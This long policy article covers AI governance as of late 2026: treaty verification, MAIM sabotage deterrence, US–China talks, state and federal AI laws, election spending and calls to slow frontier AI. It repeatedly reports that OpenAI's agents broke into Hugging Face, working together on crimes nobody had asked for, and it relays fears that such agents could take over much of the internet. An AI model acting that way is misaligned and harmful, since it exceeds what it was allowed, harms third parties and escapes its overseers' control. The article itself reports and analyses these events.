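The New START treaty is a precedent for inspections at short notice. It allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023. The inspections had given both sides reliable information for nine years, but they could continue only while both governments wanted them.

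For AI, almost all of this is untested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing rules, including the European Union's, rely on developers to report their own training compute, and that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the figures. Engineers are still working on tamper-proof cases for chips and on devices that record everything entering and leaving a data centre.

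Export controls make it harder to verify an agreement by counting AI chips. Most advanced AI chips now come from a few companies, whose sales records would give inspectors a good first count. But the controls, which protect America's lead, also encourage China to replace American chips with its own. As it does, more of the records will belong to Chinese factories, and foreign inspectors would find those chips much harder to count.

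### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

According to the model, a severe penalty could make up for poor detection. If the risk of disaster is 10 percent and the loss is 100, raising the penalty, F, from 20 to 200 lowers the required chance of detection from 45 percent to 11 percent. A court probably could not impose such a penalty on the United States or China, but each country might impose it on the other.

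In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power knows that the others will sabotage its project if it comes close to a superintelligence it could use to dominate them, so none of them tries. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. The three deny that they are calling for attacks. They say states already have the means and motive to threaten sabotage, and that it would be better to make the situation stable.

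According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or with secretly corrupting a model, and end with the destruction of data centres or chip factories. The threat works as a deterrent only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it. MAIM therefore needs much of the same information as a treaty, but governments would have to get it from spies instead of inspectors.

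*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises further objections. An attack on a data centre could escalate, even to nuclear war. The threat works only if the other government already believes it, and there is always a danger that someone "doesn't get the word". As chips and software improve, dangerous projects will need less equipment and become harder to find, so the arrangement would probably be temporary. Governments that expected sabotage might train AIs to strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, which could make the AIs more likely to seek power.

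Some of these objections don't favour racing over deterrence, because a race could also lead to war, as the paper concedes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that if the government making the threats announces which of its own AI facilities it would fight to protect, it tells its enemies which ones are valuable and perhaps vulnerable.

A government could also mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, both companies were on friendly terms with the same government. If American agents had escaped into a Chinese laboratory's computers instead, Beijing could have seen it as the start of a sabotage campaign. A government that relied on MAIM would badly need a way to tell its rivals quickly that an attack was unintended.

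### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have begun to set up regular talks on AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed at the White House to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November, which the newspaper took to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that month.

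The White House did not say what would count as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set limits on the talks, writing that they must not "drift toward global governance". On 10 November Bessent described a modest agenda. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

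Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry mentioned only keeping AI under human control and named no limit on weapons. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding broadens an existing idea. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

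The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. At the summit he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

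So far the two countries have not agreed to limit training, count chips or admit inspectors. The incident channel could still help by reducing the danger of mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do little to catch cheating, because a cheater would simply not report it.

### What has the United Nations done?

In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted without a vote a non-binding American resolution in favour of safe AI. In August 2025 it created a regular conference on how to govern AI and a scientific panel whose yearly reports can inform governments but not bind them.

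The Security Council discussed the subject on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that countries begin with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a worldwide alert system. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump had told the General Assembly the day before the session that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

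Poorer countries worry instead about being denied the technology. Pakistan's representative warned the Council that safety measures must not become a way to do this. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. China presents it as a way to share AI, and its members would probably resist a treaty that preserved the American lead.

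Amodei's order makes sense because inspectors could gain experience with a narrow ban before anyone trusted them with a broad one. But the Security Council could not force the United States or China to accept even the narrow ban, since each can veto its resolutions.

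## How have these arguments fared in politics?

Politicians have mostly considered measures much milder than a treaty, and the sharpest fights have been in the United States. The first big test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused a disaster.

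a16z, Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed it. Critics argued that start-ups depend on open-weight models, and that no company would publish one if it might have to pay for what strangers did with it. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His stated reason was narrower than the critics' case. He objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a high-risk setting could be just as dangerous. He also said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

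Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the state's present law on frontier AI. It also applies to models based on their size, so the use of size can hardly have been his whole objection to the earlier bill. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, but it has no audit or shutdown requirements. The industry failed to prevent regulation in California, but it helped make the law much milder.

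### Washington against the states

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump cancelled an order by President Biden that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. In July his administration published its AI Action Plan, which Dean Ball helped write. The plan relied on the investors' two main arguments, that red tape holds American companies back and that China will overtake them if it does. It encouraged open-weight models and recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules before giving that state money. But it also called for government experts to test leading models for dangers to national security, which goes further than a strict believer in permissionless innovation would like.

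State laws worried the industry more than federal ones. In 2024 Thierer proposed that Congress stop the states from making new AI rules during a "learning period", and in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium of this kind. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would overload small companies with paperwork and help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

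The vote was mostly about who should regulate AI, so the lopsided result is weak evidence that senators opposed light regulation. Republican governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their own laws, such as those protecting children, and Congress was offering nothing to replace them. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. A libertarian could have voted either way, since the moratorium would have reduced regulation by increasing federal power.

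Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy organisation EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission could not override state laws either.

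The pressure sometimes worked without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. The state replaced it with a milder law in May 2026.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like California's. In February, the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a state house committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the senate. Fiefia then ran for the state senate and beat the sitting Republican in the June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. He plans to bring the bill back. His victory shows that he could oppose the White House on an AI law and still win a Republican primary, though it doesn't prove that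 Utah's Republicans wanted such a law.

### One rulebook or fewer rules?

A company that operates in every state has a reasonable complaint about differing laws. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, gave the example of some laws that require websites to check users' ages and others that restrict the personal information needed to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers also thought small businesses would suffer most and might withdraw from some states.

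His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so more than nine-tenths of the estimate depends on the group's guess about how much state laws slow adoption.

The complaint about differing laws is also an argument for uniform rules, which could be strict. Congress has had trouble agreeing on how strict they should be. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states objected. One of them, Fiefia, later said three years is "a lifetime in AI".

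The two representatives introduced a fuller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations to publish safety plans and report accidents. States could not add their own requirements on those subjects or on audits. After a first look at the bill, the blogger thezvi warned in *AI #179 Part 2* that a single official in the Commerce Department would enforce the federal rules, and that states could not step in if that official chose not to.

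On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a different version. It would make the federal rules a floor, overriding weaker state laws but not stronger ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor would protect the states' power to experiment but leave many of the differences between state laws that companies complain about. Butler suggested that Congress could avoid this by matching the strongest state protections. The industry's response to his offer would show how much it also wants fewer rules, since it could accept if it only wanted uniformity.

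### The laws that passed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The legislature's version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, reduced the fines and brought the bill closer to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

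Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after Schruers's group asked him to veto it. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July, and California with SB 813 in September. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve independent private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That plan resembled the insurance schemes some libertarians favour, except that the state would have chosen the inspectors.

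In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, for breaking the AI Act. But the EU had just postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from that month to December 2027 at the earliest. Companies had complained that the technical standards weren't ready, and many European politicians feared falling further behind America. This result fits Hayek's argument quite well, because the delayed rules cover how employers and banks will use AI, which is what officials know least about.

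All these governments rejected the claim that existing law is enough, but none capped compute or required developers to get a licence before training a model. The industry's opponents have therefore won many arguments about disclosure but hardly any about stopping AI development.

### What the money bought

Opponents and supporters of regulation both tried to influence the November 2026 US elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. A rival group, Public First, wants stronger safeguards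 and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while a few races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

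Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but this is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave mostly to people in safe seats and more than nine in ten House members who seek re-election usually win. Close races would be a better test, but little of the money went to them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described both networks changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. Sledge's figures, as relayed in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), show that by late October the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

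The biggest fight was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores's loss was the industry's most famous victory, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Some of the advertisements against Bores didn't mention his law and instead attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration police. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir. Voters never had to choose between regulating AI and leaving it alone, so the money may have defeated Bores without persuading anyone to favor light regulation.

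The victory also cost the network future donations. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but she still lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The AI money may not have caused her defeat, because Republicans lost all over the country. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Musk spent roughly $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

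Public First can't easily claim the result as a win for its ideas either. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. But Public First also backed Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote the Colorado law, and both won seats in Congress.

Politicians who received help from opponents of AI regulation did not always agree with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI laws that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails. Donors may still benefit, since a senator who takes their calls can help to block a bill. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

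### What voters think

NBC's exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Neither that report nor NDTV Profit's gives the full questions or the number of voters interviewed.

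The second question joins two subjects that voters may see very differently. On the same day, local voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Many people who dislike data centres are thinking of their electricity bills, so the yes answers would have included both people who fear higher bills and people who fear extinction.

Two surveys from 2025 have clearer questions. The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, and 10 percent were more excited. Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, and 9 percent chose speed.

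The Gallup result is bad news for accelerationists, because respondents accepted the downside of regulation that worries accelerationists most. But the question doesn't mention China or patients waiting for cures, and "rules for AI safety and data security" could mean something as mild as SB 53, so the result shows little about how many people would support a halt.

### The companies call for a slower pace

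In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Altman told reporters at the Capitol that it was very important, but he would not use the word "deceleration".

On 12 September Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He thought the pause that people had proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had since changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of agents working together on crimes nobody had asked for. He feared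 that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to allow this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, which might require exemptions from competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while still denying China advanced chips.

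The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, all expressed support. They did not all support the same thing. Altman promised to admit evaluators but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law, and he said pacing did not mean stopping. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Nadella wanted open-weight models to thrive alongside closed ones.

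David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves the frontier and could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. They did not need a law for that, he argued, and should not demand their preferred regulations as the price. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thought the leaders wanted to slow down competitors who were catching up. (Hotz's June blog post, as its readers understood it, was similarly suspicious of the companies' motives.)

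Sacks is right that either company could have slowed down on its own. But a company that slowed down alone would fall behind the other without making AI much safer, which is why Amodei wanted them to act together. Gomez has a better argument, because the public would need some way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

Stigler's theory predicts that leading companies will ask for rules that burden their rivals. The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. That autumn someone leaked a bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. In *AI #191*, thezvi describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A weaker bill would be an odd choice if Anthropic mainly wanted heavy regulation to keep rivals out. But a large company might also want weak rules to avoid stronger ones, and the leaked bill fits that suspicion well.

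In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei from the other side. Amodei had compared his evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank severely, and that nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

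### Trump's answer

Trump refused to slow AI down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A Chinese state newspaper called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Fear of losing to China had become the most effective argument against regulation in Washington, and it worked even when the heads of the leading American companies were asking for more time.

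On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four things:

- controls to monitor its models and stop them from breaking into other computers
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of its board to oversee the whole system.

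The Accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) quotes Trump describing it as "self-policing". Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice-President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The Accord has no common auditor or agreed way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could keep the same promise in very different ways.

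Libertarians could reasonably welcome this, since nobody has to ask an official for permission. But the companies' earlier promises didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and the Accord sets no penalty for breaking the new ones. Its signatories also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

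Open-weight models, Hotz's favourite cause, have done better than any other part of the case against regulation. In the summer the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, signed a letter defending open weights, as did a16z and many other companies. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names later. thezvi thought they had given up nothing by signing. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software, and would profit if the models were free. Their support helps Hotz's cause, but it is little evidence that his argument about the balance of power convinced them.

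### After the election

In November, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law requiring companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and govern the pace of progress more generally. He still thinks stopping AI is neither possible nor desirable. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also opposes any broad override of state laws, which is Leading the Future's main demand.

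Some campaigners have gone to court instead. In November a group of non-profits sued several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, under California's general law against unfair business practices, to stop them from releasing new models. Libertarians often argue that existing law can deal with AI, but probably few of them want a judge to use it to block new models.

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system goes wrong. Democrats will also govern 30 states, so state legislatures may well act before Congress.

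A federal law would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, an override would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Supporters of light regulation have lost most of the recent public arguments, but they need only the president and a minority in Congress to keep federal law as it is.
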